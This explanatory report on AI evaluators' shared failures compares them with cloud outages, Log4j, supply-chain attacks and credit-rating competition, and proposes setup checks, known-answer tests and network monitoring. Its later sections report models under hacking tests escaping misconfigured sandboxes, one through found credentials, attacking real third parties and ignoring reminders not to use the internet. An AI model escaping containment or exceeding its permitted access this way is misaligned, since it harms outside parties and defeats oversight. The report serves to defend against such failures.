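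According to Microsoft (2026), three conditions triggered the defect: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the gateways that handle email, and North American use was at its peak. Together they were within normal limits and would have been harmless without the defect. According to the preliminary report, nearly 14% of capacity was out of service, which would have left each remaining server with about 16% more work than usual (1/0.86 ≈ 1.16) even before the Teams traffic arrived. Each server that stopped responding passed its load to the others, which had the same defect, and at the worst point more than 80% were unresponsive.

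Microsoft runs two gateway systems so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the other. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Says More Than 80% of Gateway Servers Went Unresponsive* (2026), Teams had moved from one to the other about 15 hours before the outage began. The route Microsoft had built as a backup therefore carried extra load into the defective gateway. Email could not move off that gateway on the same scale.

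### Seven outages in six days

The Microsoft outage was the first of a series. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) dates it to November 11. Teams traffic moved that evening, but Microsoft records no effect on email until the next day. Six more organisations had trouble by November 17.

| Date in November 2026 | Organisation | Explanation so far |
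|---|---|---|
| 12–13 | Microsoft 365 | Dormant defect in a July fix |
| 13 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Two incompatible types of router |
| 16 | United Airlines | Tool for calculating aircraft weights was unavailable |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug |
| 17 | Apple | Internal update |
| 17 | Marriott | Unspecified technical issue |
| 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | Systems did not restart after security patching |

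The US government, Microsoft, United, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Marriott all said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or came from a cyberattack. Companies don't always know the cause of an outage within days, and some have reasons to play it down, but the explanations for the two largest failures, at the FAA and Microsoft, are specific enough to test. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the FAA's network contractor found that two kinds of router could not work together and flooded the system with messages. The problem spread to 17 of the agency's 22 regional control centres and stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. The FAA paused the installation of new routers and disabled the 68 already in place (Moon, 2026, *FAA suspends installation of router that led to a ground stop*). Neither step would have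 fixed Microsoft's outage, which required engineers to reverse a change to Windows code.

A single cause made many FAA control centres fail, but the FAA and Microsoft outages, which happened a day apart, had different causes. Marriott's explanation is too vague to confirm or exclude any cause.

A cluster of outages in one week is more likely to be a coincidence than it may seem. Suppose that newsworthy outages happen independently, at an average of two a week. The chance of seven or more in a given week is 0.45%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is 21%. If the average is three a week, the latter chance is 83%. There is no agreed list of newsworthy outages from which to calculate the real average, so we can infer very little from the number in one week alone.

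The average also changes with public attention. Whittaker's *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* (2026) argues that a big outage puts people and journalists on edge, so they treat the next small one as news. He points out that Microsoft's previous outage lasted longer and drew much less notice. In the example, if a big outage made reporters cover an average of four outages a week instead of two, the chance of seven or more reports in a week would rise from 0.45% to 11%, even if no more systems failed.

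Patching is the most plausible partial link between the outages. In October, researchers using AI found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide, and authorities urged everyone to update. The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said patching after this alert was why some NSA systems had not come back up. Grantham-Philips and colleagues add that the PHP work also caused some limited outages elsewhere. If several organisations had gone down because of the same patch, that would have been a common-mode failure, but the NSA is the only one of the seven that anyone has publicly connected to PHP. Whittaker attributes the outages to decades of neglected maintenance. Like running AI tests without monitoring, neglected maintenance makes failures more frequent everywhere but doesn't cause them to happen at the same time.

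### How one component gets into thousands of products

A website's owner usually knows whether the site uses PHP, but most software dependencies are harder to see. Programmers build on libraries, which are ready-made pieces of code, and those libraries build on others. If a programmer chooses ten libraries that each need five others, and each of those needs five more, the finished product contains 310 libraries (10 + 50 + 250, assuming no overlap), of which the programmer picked only ten.

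Log4j became the standard example of a flaw in shared software in December 2021. It is a free Java library, maintained by volunteers, that programs use to record events such as errors and logins. Since 2013, version 2 had contained a flaw that let an attacker take over a computer by getting a program to record a specially written message. Google engineers counted more than 17,000 affected packages in the main public collection of Java software, about 4% of the total. Their earlier count also included packages that used a related part of Log4j. In more than 80% of the packages in that earlier count, the library was at least two steps down the chain of dependencies, where their authors might never have noticed it.

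Many organisations could not tell whether they were running Log4j. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the case, reported in 2022 that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. It also found fewer attacks than many experts had predicted, so harm is not always as widespread as exposure.

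Some people put flaws into shared components on purpose. On September 8, 2025, attackers tricked Josh Junon, who maintained several popular packages on npm, the main public source of JavaScript components, into giving them access to his account. They published altered versions of 18 packages, including chalk and debug, that could redirect cryptocurrency payments. Together, the packages normally had more than two billion downloads a week. Others soon noticed the change, and the altered versions were gone after about two hours. By then, the security firm Wiz estimated, those versions had reached about one in ten of the cloud systems it could observe, though the attackers seem to have made very little money.

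Attackers look for components with many users and little protection, while accidental flaws can appear anywhere. The Inspect harness and its collection of ready-made tests are therefore more attractive targets than any single AI evaluator's private code. An altered version of either could leak several developers' secrets at once or change their models' scores.

Users of Log4j needed to install the new version immediately, while users of chalk were safer if they waited a day. If an evaluator always installs the latest harness, it will pass a bad release on to its clients before anyone has noticed the problem, but if it never updates, it will keep making old scoring errors.

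### What a software bill of materials reveals

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components, with their suppliers, versions and dependencies on one another. A US executive order promoted such lists for government software in May 2021, seven months before the Log4j flaw became public. An organisation that had them for all its products could have searched for "log4j-core" and found most affected systems in minutes. A similar search for chalk in September 2025 would have found the altered version.

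However, the list helps only once somebody knows which component is flawed. In November 2021, before the Log4j flaw was public, a complete and accurate list would have included Log4j without causing alarm. The list can also create unnecessary work, because a program may contain a library without ever using the flawed part. It can miss code that a programmer copied from elsewhere without keeping its name.

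Bills of materials also tend to leave out settings and data, which were important in most of the failures described here. CrowdStrike's faulty file was configuration data. Microsoft's defect was in a configuration specific to its email service, not in standard Windows, so an entry reading "Windows" would have been accurate but would not have revealed the defect. An ordinary bill of materials would also not have shown the open internet connection at Irregular, because every component could have been the right version.

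### Where the comparison holds for evaluators

Irregular, much like CrowdStrike, prepared one configuration and used it for many clients. In either case, the usual remedy of switching to a backup would not have helped a client whose backup had the same settings.

Evaluators' clients also have hidden dependencies. OpenAI and Google had no obvious way to know that their models were attacking the same fictional company, with the same real domain, as Anthropic's. Confidentiality makes these dependencies harder to detect than those in cloud computing. Anyone can look up which region a cloud service runs in, but a developer may not know who an evaluator's other clients are.

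Clients of a cloud provider cannot inspect its control systems, so Signal's engineers could not have found the flaw in the DNS Enactor, however careful they were. This is one reason financial regulators have begun to supervise critical technology suppliers themselves. AI developers are somewhat better off. Anthropic ran the tests itself and could have checked the connection, so it had less excuse than an AWS client for not knowing. But it still could not see what Irregular was doing for other developers.

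The largest difference is how soon people notice a failure.

| Case | How long the flaw lay dormant | From first known harm to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, 2025 | Not published | 50 minutes to find the source |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | About five months | Withdrawn after 78 minutes |
| Microsoft 365, 2026 | More than three months | Users noticed almost at once |
| Log4j, 2021 | Eight years | Maintainers already knew of the flaw |
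| Irregular, 2026 | Unknown | About six months |

Dormant flaws are common in ordinary software too. The Irregular case differs because the harm also went unnoticed. An email outage prompts millions of complaints within minutes. But when a model went outside its test in January, the exercise continued and the clients got the service they expected, so nobody at Anthropic noticed anything missing.

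Log4j is a closer parallel than the outages in this respect. It kept recording events correctly for eight years while exposing the computers it ran on, just as Irregular's environments kept producing test results. Measurement errors are even harder to notice because there is no intruder who might leave traces.

Outages are also easier for the client to notice than bad evaluations. A company knows when its cloud service stops and can switch to another or wait. A falsely reassuring evaluation looks exactly like a good one, so the developer has no reason to look for a replacement.

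During the AWS outage, the company's customer support site moved to another region, as it was designed to do in an emergency. The site could also bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. But the system responded with invalid answers, and the site locked out legitimate users for almost three hours. Similarly, a developer that has a second evaluator on call in case the first cannot deliver is prepared for a missed deadline, but not for a mistaken report delivered on time.

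The case closest to a measurement error is perhaps the one in which an automatic system took working equipment out of service because health checks gave wrong readings. AWS responded by limiting how much capacity a load balancer, which distributes traffic, can remove after failed checks. Developers could similarly limit how far they relax a model's safeguards based on one evaluator's result.

### Staged rollout

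In a staged rollout, a supplier gives a change to a few clients or machines and checks the results before extending it to the rest. Evaluators could likewise try a new network template, harness version or scoring script on an old model before using it on several developers' new ones. An old model is particularly useful for testing a scoring script, because the evaluator already knows roughly what score the model should get. A regrading fault like the one on the τ²-bench leaderboard would be obvious.

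Staged rollout works only for faults that appear quickly. CrowdStrike's file crashed machines soon after they received it, so a short first stage would have been enough to catch the fault. Microsoft's July fix ran everywhere for months without trouble, so more stages would have changed little unless one of them had reproduced the heavy load on the newer machines.

Irregular's fault was more like Microsoft's. Models did harm so rarely that a first client would probably have finished its campaign without an incident, and the evaluator would then have extended the faulty network to its other clients. The first stage therefore has to include a direct test for the fault, such as trying to reach the internet from every machine.

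Rolling out a repair in stages also has a drawback, because the last clients to receive it stay exposed for longer. Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests, which was sensible because the worst likely result was a less realistic test. An evaluator correcting a scoring script would do better to check the correction on old records first, because a hasty repair could put a new error into every client's results.

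A supplier also needs a way to return to an earlier version. When a faulty configuration disrupted Microsoft's Azure cloud for eight hours in October 2025, the company blocked further changes and restored the "last known good" version in phases, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*. In November 2026, its normal rollback tools could not quickly undo a change that was already months old. An evaluator can prepare for such a case by keeping the exact old environment and complete records of each run, so that it can repeat or rescore tests long after moving to a new version.

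### Fault isolation between clients

Fault isolation divides a system into parts that can fail separately. An evaluator could give each developer its own network, accounts and stored credentials. This would keep one developer's model from damaging another's test or from finding its notes, as agents did through public messages during AISI's evaluation. Separate credentials would also limit what an intruder could learn about other clients.

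But separation does little to prevent a mistake that the evaluator copies into every part. AWS ran its Enactors in three zones with the same logic, and Irregular could have given four developers separate networks built from the same faulty template. In the beta-factor model, isolation prevents cascades but leaves β for template errors as high as before. To reduce β, the evaluator has to make the parts differ in a relevant way, for example by inventing a new fictional company for each client or having different staff check each network.

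Isolation also needs testing under stress, because exceptions tend to accumulate. Redshift's regions were separate except for one lookup, and Microsoft's gateways were separate until Teams moved across. At an evaluator, the equivalent might be a shared server for software downloads or an administrator's account that works in every client's environment. A simple way to find such exceptions is to switch off one client's environment and see whether anything else breaks.

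### Dependency lists

An evaluator's dependency list would have to cover more than an ordinary software bill of materials does. Besides the harness and its version, it should include the task collection, the agent program, the scoring script, the AI judge, the network template with its allowlist of sites, and the model version the developer supplied. Such a list would have made it easier to settle who wrote the allowlist that let Kimi K3 reach GitHub, and which other testers had used it.

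Developers could also compare the lists of two evaluators before hiring both. If METR and Apollo Research both listed Inspect, a developer could ask them to use different scoring or to check one important result without it. The overlap alone would not be a reason to reject either evaluator. Comparing lists finds only shared components, and two evaluators whose lists don't overlap can still miss the same hard cases, as Knight and Leveson's students did.

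Publishing the lists in full might be unwise, since attackers could use them to choose targets and a model trained on them might learn to recognise its tests. Evaluators could instead give the lists to clients in confidence. When a fault was discovered, each evaluator could search its own records and tell the affected developers the same day.

### Published incident reports

AWS has committed to publishing a summary after any outage with broad and significant effects on customers, once the issue is closed, and to keeping it available for at least five years. According to AWS, each summary covers the scope of the impact, the contributing factors and the actions the company has taken. The commitment leaves less of the decision to people who would rather stay silent, although AWS still judges whether an outage was significant enough to require a summary.

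CrowdStrike published its technical analysis 18 days after its update. Microsoft released a preliminary report three days after the November outage began and a final one five days later, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Irregular published its account about three weeks after Anthropic informed it, a similar interval to CrowdStrike's. The account gave far less technical detail and omitted dates and the total number of incidents.

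Evaluators have some good reasons to publish less about their failures than cloud and software companies do. CrowdStrike could explain the fault involving its 21st input without revealing anything about its clients, while a full account from Irregular might reveal unreleased models, test methods that other models could learn from, and the names of companies that had been hacked. An evaluator could still publish when a fault began, how many developers and runs it affected, which checks missed it and how the repair works. Cloud providers publish partly because their clients have already seen the failure and demand an explanation. Evaluators' mistakes usually stay out of public view, so evaluators would need to promise such reports before anything goes wrong.

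## Whether more evaluators would lower the risk

If one evaluator's mistake can affect four developers, an obvious remedy is to have more evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a large and diverse pool of auditors, partly to make a single point of failure less likely. The argument has five steps:

1. A few evaluators test the models of most leading developers.
2. When one of them makes a setup error, its clients share the consequences.
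3. New evaluators would make their mistakes independently of the existing ones.
4. New evaluators would be about as skilled and careful.
5. Developers would therefore suffer fewer shared failures.

The field is small. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that nonprofits and government institutes together probably had only a few hundred full-time employees evaluating the safety of frontier models. It put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20.

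An evaluator's clients share an error only when it is in something the evaluator reuses, such as a network template or a scoring script. More evaluators would limit how many developers each of these errors affects.

The conclusion also tacitly assumes that different developers would hire different evaluators. If two new firms opened and all four developers hired both, every evaluator's mistakes would still affect every developer.

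### Whether newcomers would make different mistakes

Separate organisations at least don't share a network, and the faults at Irregular and UK AISI in 2026 were unrelated. But a new evaluator will probably hire people from the existing ones and build its tests on Inspect, so it will repeat some of their mistakes.

Organisations can also take part in a test without being able to catch each other's errors. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three joint testing exercises by an international network of ten government institutes. In each, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, for example, Singapore and the UK led the testing and analysis. Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any models. A fault in the software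 that ran the models could have affected every institute's tasks, however many institutes signed the report.

Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over the computers, funding and model access it needs. In the twelve African evaluation projects they also studied, evaluators who controlled only the design never had more than partial independence. Their evidence comes from published documents, so it may miss unrecorded work. Still, the distinction is useful for counting evaluators. A new evaluator that writes its own questions but runs them in an older evaluator's environment adds a second opinion only on the questions.

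### How good the newcomers need to be

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that five developers share an evaluator with a 2% chance of a serious setup error per round. If harm grows in proportion to the number of developers affected, replacing the shared evaluator with five independent ones reduces expected harm only if their average error rate is below 2%. If harm grows with the square of that number, the replacement reduces expected harm as long as each new evaluator has an error rate below about 7.7%. Switching to noticeably worse evaluators can therefore make sense for someone who mainly fears simultaneous failures, but not for someone who cares about the total number of errors.

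New rules may make quality harder to maintain. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for outside evaluation. If demand grows faster than the number of experts, weak evaluators will find clients. A shortage could also excuse some developers from outside evaluation, because according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the EU code's requirement depends on whether developers can find qualified evaluators. That is a good reason to want more evaluators even if shared failures were not a concern.

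The effect of adding evaluators depends on whether they bring in new experts or only divide up the existing ones. Splitting a team of 30 into six evaluators would add no expertise, and each would need its own security and computing staff. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund evaluation as a public good, with programmes to recruit and pay top specialists from other professions. That would increase the number of specialists, but if they all worked for one public institute, they would still share its mistakes.

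### The case for a small field

The best argument for having few evaluators is that each learns which results are normal by testing several developers' models. If three models solve a task and a fourth fails every attempt in the same way, the evaluator has reason to suspect the fourth model's connection or settings. An evaluator with one client would have nothing to compare the result with and might report that the model lacks the ability.

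Shared tests also make it easier to compare developers' models. If one model scores 40% on one evaluator's hacking test and a rival scores 60% on another evaluator's test, nobody can tell whether the difference comes from the models or the tests. A government deciding which model needs stronger safeguards would learn more from giving every model the same slightly flawed test than from a different test for each, if the flaw affects all the models about equally.

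Repairs are faster too, because one fix protects every client, as it did at Irregular.

Finally, every evaluator with access to unreleased models is another organisation that could leak them. This may be the hardest objection for supporters of a larger field to answer, because evaluators need that access to be useful, and having it makes them targets for attack.

### METR's security incidents

In August, METR (2026) described two incidents that show how such attacks happen. With help from security consultants, it had concluded that nobody accessed sensitive information in either.

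In March, a METR researcher without access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The program for controlling them was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw silently turned the check off and left the program open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked an agent for its access key and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to run public models, consuming about $600,000 in credits that a developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own evaluations use enormous amounts of computing.

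In early May, METR received a warning that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers probed its public systems with AI agents and tried to trick its staff into giving up login details. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database of evaluation results, and a bug could have let outsiders read unpublished ones, including some sensitive model output that should not have been in the database. METR took the service offline during the attack but restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, which an independent researcher then found and reported. The attackers had tried the same service in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug.

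The May campaign supports the argument against concentration, because an evaluator with access to several developers' models is an attractive target, and one successful intrusion could expose all of those models. But the March theft suggests that adding evaluators could raise the risk. METR suspects that the attacker was searching newly registered websites for exposed keys. Any evaluator with a careless researcher could have been the victim, and a larger field would contain more such researchers.

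The effect on secrecy depends on how developers use the extra evaluators. Suppose that each evaluator has a 5% chance per year of a leak that exposes all its clients' secrets, and that leaks are independent.

| Arrangement for four developers | Chance that at least one developer is exposed | Average number exposed per year |
|---|---|---|
| All share one evaluator | 5% | 0.20 |
| Each has its own evaluator | 18.5% | 0.20 |
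| Each uses the same four evaluators | 18.5% | 0.74 |

Spreading the developers among more evaluators makes leaks more frequent but smaller. The average amount leaked rises only when each developer gives its secrets to more organisations. The 5% chance of a breach would vary between arrangements, because a shared evaluator attracts more attackers but can afford better defences. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal systems, and a firm with five employees might struggle to do both.

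### What happened when Fitch entered the ratings market

Credit ratings offer a well-known counterexample to the claim that newcomers would be just as good. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied corporate bonds, where Fitch grew from a small agency into a serious rival of Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of the ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch's growth varied by industry, so they could test whether the two older agencies' ratings changed more where Fitch gained more market share.

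They measured the quality of those ratings in three ways:

- **Level.** Ratings rose with competition. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one firm in five had a rating one step higher. With stricter controls for differences between firms, it was about one in nine, and the evidence was weaker.
- **Bond prices.** Ratings explained less of the variation in bond yields, the returns that investors demand for taking on risk.
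- **Defaults.** In industries where Fitch had a small share, firms that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Becker and Milbourn favor an explanation based on reputation. An agency that expects large profits for years has a strong reason to protect its good name, and competition reduces those profits, which weakens that reason. They tried to rule out other causes, for example by predicting Fitch's later growth in each industry from its share in 1995, before most of the changes they were studying.

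Later research casts doubt on part of this. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for hidden differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Fitch may have had a larger share in industries that deserved higher ratings, in which case competition need not have inflated them. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that, between 2000 and 2016, Moody's and S&P gave government debt higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, did.

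Competition has also improved quality in some markets. Becker and Milbourn cite a study in which ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P challenged the only established agency. They also cite positive effects of competition among analysts who forecast companies' results. Investors who use those forecasts pay for them indirectly and soon find out whether a forecast was right.

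AI evaluation resembles bond rating more than forecasting, because the developer controls access and a mistaken result may go undiscovered for years. The theory about profits fits less well, since donors or taxpayers fund many evaluators. But a developer with many evaluators to choose from can more easily stop inviting a strict one. The bond research makes it unsafe to assume that competition would raise standards, though it doesn't prove that a larger field would lower them.

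### Choosing the most lenient evaluator

With more evaluators, developers would find it easier to pick one that tends to find little wrong. Choosing evaluators this way probably does not explain Becker and Milbourn's results, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly all public US corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid. AI developers have more control over who evaluates them than those issuers did, because they decide who may test an unreleased model.

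Selection can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and each evaluator independently has a 20% chance of missing it. The table gives the chance that the danger has no effect on the developer's decision under two policies.

| Evaluators hired | Developer relies on the most reassuring result | Developer acts on any alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
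| 3 | 49% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.03% |

The same five evaluators can therefore make a developer much safer or much less safe. Outsiders can't easily check the policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that developers sometimes don't disclose who their evaluators are, so readers may not know how many results a developer left out.

*Race to the Top* (Wang and Xu, 2015) analyses a related problem in a theoretical model of credit ratings. More competition inflates ratings when issuers decide which ones get published, but reduces the inflation when agencies can also publish ratings that nobody ordered. By this reasoning, new evaluators would be most valuable where they can test without an invitation, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's published models.

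A common reply is that a third party should assign the evaluators. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. In a trial of 473 plants, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to 233 of them, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had independent agencies repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors a bonus for accuracy. The development research organisation 3ie reports that false claims of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants in the new system reduced their pollution.

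Assignment could prevent developers from choosing lenient evaluators, but the trial tested several changes together, so the effect of assignment alone is unclear. Assignment also requires enough qualified candidates. If only two organisations can run a hacking test well, assigning one at random adds little, and including weaker candidates could lower the average quality. Assignment also doesn't prevent honest setup errors. The trial's repeated measurements might have caught those, because a different agency made them. In Illinois, the developer apparently still picks its own auditor, since SB 315 requires it to "retain" one.

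### When a better shared method gives worse results

Even if one evaluator is better than all the others, it may not be best for everyone to use it. Economists and computer scientists have studied a similar problem, called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that this can make decisions worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces and never breaks down.

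In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available on its list. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared ranking that is more accurate.

Take three candidates who would be worth 200, 100 and 0 to a firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared ranking does so 59% of the time. (This uses the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor, here 2 for a firm's own ranking and 2.15 for the shared one.) A firm's average gain then depends on what both firms do:

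| The firm uses | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Its own ranking | 124.1 | 123.0 |
| The shared ranking | 127.2 | 123.3 |

Each firm does better by switching to the shared ranking, whatever the other firm does. But when both switch, each gets 123.3 on average instead of 124.1. The firm that chooses second has to take the second-ranked candidate on the shared list. With its own list, it could take the highest-ranked candidate remaining, who might be a good candidate the other list had ranked too low.

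The loss in this example is under 1%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one case with a loss of about 4% and another, with three firms, in which the difference is tiny. If the shared ranking is much more accurate, using it is better for everyone. In one common ranking model, sharing makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there.

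The hiring model's central assumption does not fit developers that share an evaluator. In the model, one firm's choice takes a candidate away from the other, but Anthropic's test result does not use up anything OpenAI needs. If the shared evaluator is more accurate, the average number of wrong results falls. The argument against sharing has to depend on the greater harm when several developers are wrong at once, which the model leaves out.

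The model fits better when two evaluators divide their time on a single AI system. Suppose there are twenty possible dangers and each evaluator can investigate one thoroughly. If both follow the same priority list, the second evaluator will take the second item. If the second evaluator makes its own list, it may investigate a danger that the first wrongly ranked near the bottom, so its list can be more useful than the shared one even if it is worse overall.

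Developers may also share an incentive to hire the evaluator with the best record, even if the field as a whole would be safer with some of them using another one. A developer that hired a less experienced evaluator for variety would bear the drawbacks alone but share the benefit with its competitors.

### Three proposals that people often combine

"More evaluators" can mean more organisations in the market, a second evaluator for each model, or one evaluator using several methods, and each of these addresses a different problem.

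| Proposal | Errors at a shared evaluator | False redundancy | Organisations with a developer's secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| More evaluators in the market | Reach fewer developers, if clients spread out | No direct effect | No change |
| A second evaluator for each model | Easier to detect when results disagree | Remains a risk if the two share components or blind spots | One more |
| Different methods within one evaluator | Still reach every client if they affect all the methods | Less likely | No change |

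More evaluators in the market would address the problem of many developers sharing the same few, but each developer could still have only one outside result and no way to tell if it was wrong.

Adding a second evaluator for each model mainly helps catch measurement errors. It works badly against containment errors because the second evaluator needs its own test environment. If each environment has a 2% chance of an unintended internet connection, using two evaluators means almost a 4% chance that at least one environment has one. For dangerous hacking tests, it may therefore be safer to have the second evaluator inspect the first one's environment and rescore its records than to have it run every attack again.

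An evaluator can address false redundancy by using different methods, such as attack exercises and an examination of the model's internals. No additional organization needs access to the developer's secrets, and the team can compare the results in detail. But the methods can still fail together if the same people choose the priorities, maintain the computers and write the conclusions. For example, an incorrect record of which model version the developer supplied could invalidate all the results.

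A new evaluator would probably help most in a risk area where nearly every developer now depends on one firm. Hacking tests, where developers rely heavily on Irregular, are the clearest example. A capable second firm would give developers an alternative there, while a tenth organisation testing for deception might mostly compete with the existing ones for the same researchers.

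## Measures against shared evaluator failures

Hiring a second firm for hacking tests would not have closed the open internet connection at Irregular, but several cheaper measures might have. Some measures prevent a setup error or detect it early. Others limit how many developers an error affects, warn the remaining clients or keep a replacement evaluator ready.

### Checking the setup before a run

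The measure that takes the least work is a written agreement on what each test may access, which model version and harness it uses, and who checks each point. It takes a few hours of staff time. Irregular plans to work with its clients to document each exercise's setup and assumptions. Whether this would have changed the outcome of the 2026 case depends on which account of the cause is right. If Irregular's staff meant the network to be online, writing that down would have exposed the contradiction with the prompt. If nobody had configured the isolation, as Lahav said, both companies would have signed a document that wrongly described the test as offline. The agreement therefore needs to include evidence, such as the output of a connection test and the name of the person who ran it.

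*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 31, 2026) contains rules for every organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model, and the evaluator should verify this before every evaluation.

A quick check could still have missed some of the ways out of Irregular's environments. Loading a web page from the model's container would have revealed the direct connection that Claude Opus 4.7 used. To find the route that two other Claude models took, a tester would have had to repeat the test from the target machines. Mythos 5 got out with credentials it found inside the exercise, so a tester without those credentials might have found nothing.

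Anthropic's rules partly address this by having the model study the configuration and then try to escape before the evaluation, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. A model that searches the way Mythos 5 did has a better chance of finding stray credentials. But Anthropic wants a long trial, and Irregular usually has two or three days for a whole campaign. Anthropic also wants the trial run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. A trial in a sealed copy can't show whether someone left the connection open in the real environment, so evaluators need both the trial and a separate check of that connection.

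Repeating a check helps a great deal if each attempt has an independent chance of finding the fault. Suppose a fault would otherwise last through ten campaigns, and a check before each one finds it 90% of the time. The expected number of exposed campaigns falls from 10 to about 0.11 (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + ...). If the check doesn't cover the route that is open, all ten campaigns remain exposed however often staff repeat it.

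Anthropic also asks evaluators to confirm that each task has a solution, because models that face an impossible task tend to look for a solution elsewhere. This check would not have prevented the two incidents in which a target became unreachable partway through the run. In both, the evaluator needed a program that ended the exercise when the target stopped responding, and in the January incident it also needed a working abort command.

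The rules also say that evaluators should write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". If the network turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but the statement would be false and would give the model a reason to think that whatever it reaches is simulated. Rewording takes almost no effort, and Anthropic's replays suggest that it would have stopped some of the attacks by Opus 4.7. It would have been less effective with Mythos 5, which often ignored a reminder after a few more turns.

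Evaluations that developers run themselves also need such checks. Anthropic searched its own recent evaluations and found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. In the spring, it had flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems including broken tasks and misconfiguration. People build training environments and evaluations in similar ways, so setup errors may be fairly common in both.

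### Known-answer tests for scoring

To detect a broken grader, which a network check would miss, an evaluator can put runs with known results through the whole harness before testing a new model.

| Run with a known answer | Expected result | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Full marks | Broken task or grader |
| Agent that does nothing | Zero | Task that anyone passes without working |
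| Correct solution followed by an abrupt ending | Full marks | Grader that never runs |
| Refusal | Recorded as a refusal | Refusals counted as inability |
| Solution copied from the internet | Flagged as cheating | Leaked answers that nobody checks for |
| Older model with an established score | About the same score | Faults in the connection or settings |

A reference solution that ended abruptly would have exposed HAL's largest error, in which the harness stored a zero for conversations that never formally closed. One that ended normally would have passed without revealing the error, so including unusual cases matters more than adding ordinary ones.

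If a fault affects a fraction *f* of runs and the evaluator tries *n* randomly chosen cases, the chance of catching it is

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

An evaluator needs 29 cases to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 10% of runs, and 149 cases for a fault that affects 2%. Computing costs are modest, but people have to write the solutions and keep them away from the models. The evaluator also has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the harness, the agent program or the AI judge.

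These tests check whether the harness scores a run correctly, not whether the task measures a real danger. They also cover only the situations their authors thought of. CrowdStrike's tests missed a fault because they all allowed any value in the 21st position. If evaluators copied one another's test cases, they would share the gaps. A second team can catch more errors by repeating the evaluation. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators publish enough for others to repeat a test where feasible. For dangerous hacking exercises, they could give the details to one other evaluator in confidence.

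An evaluator can test its alarms on the same principle as known-answer tests. During a trial run, it sends a harmless request to its own server outside the test and measures how long the monitoring takes to stop the exercise. In the Irregular case, where known-answer tests would not have helped because the scoring was not at fault, this drill would have found both the open connection and the lack of an alarm.

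### Who reads the logs

Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews of only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Small samples often miss rare events. A random 1% sample of the runs in Anthropic's first search would have had a 5.9% chance of including at least one of the six harmful runs, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance.

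Irregular's objection that the logs are full of attacks by design applies to transcripts but much less to network traffic. A test that is meant to be offline should make no connections to outside addresses except the link to the model, so any other connection can trigger an alarm without anyone having to judge whether the model's behaviour is suspicious. A record of actual connections would also contain far fewer false leads than the signs of internet access that Anthropic searched its transcripts for. The objection is stronger for tests that need internet access, because the monitor has to distinguish permitted downloads from attacks on third parties.

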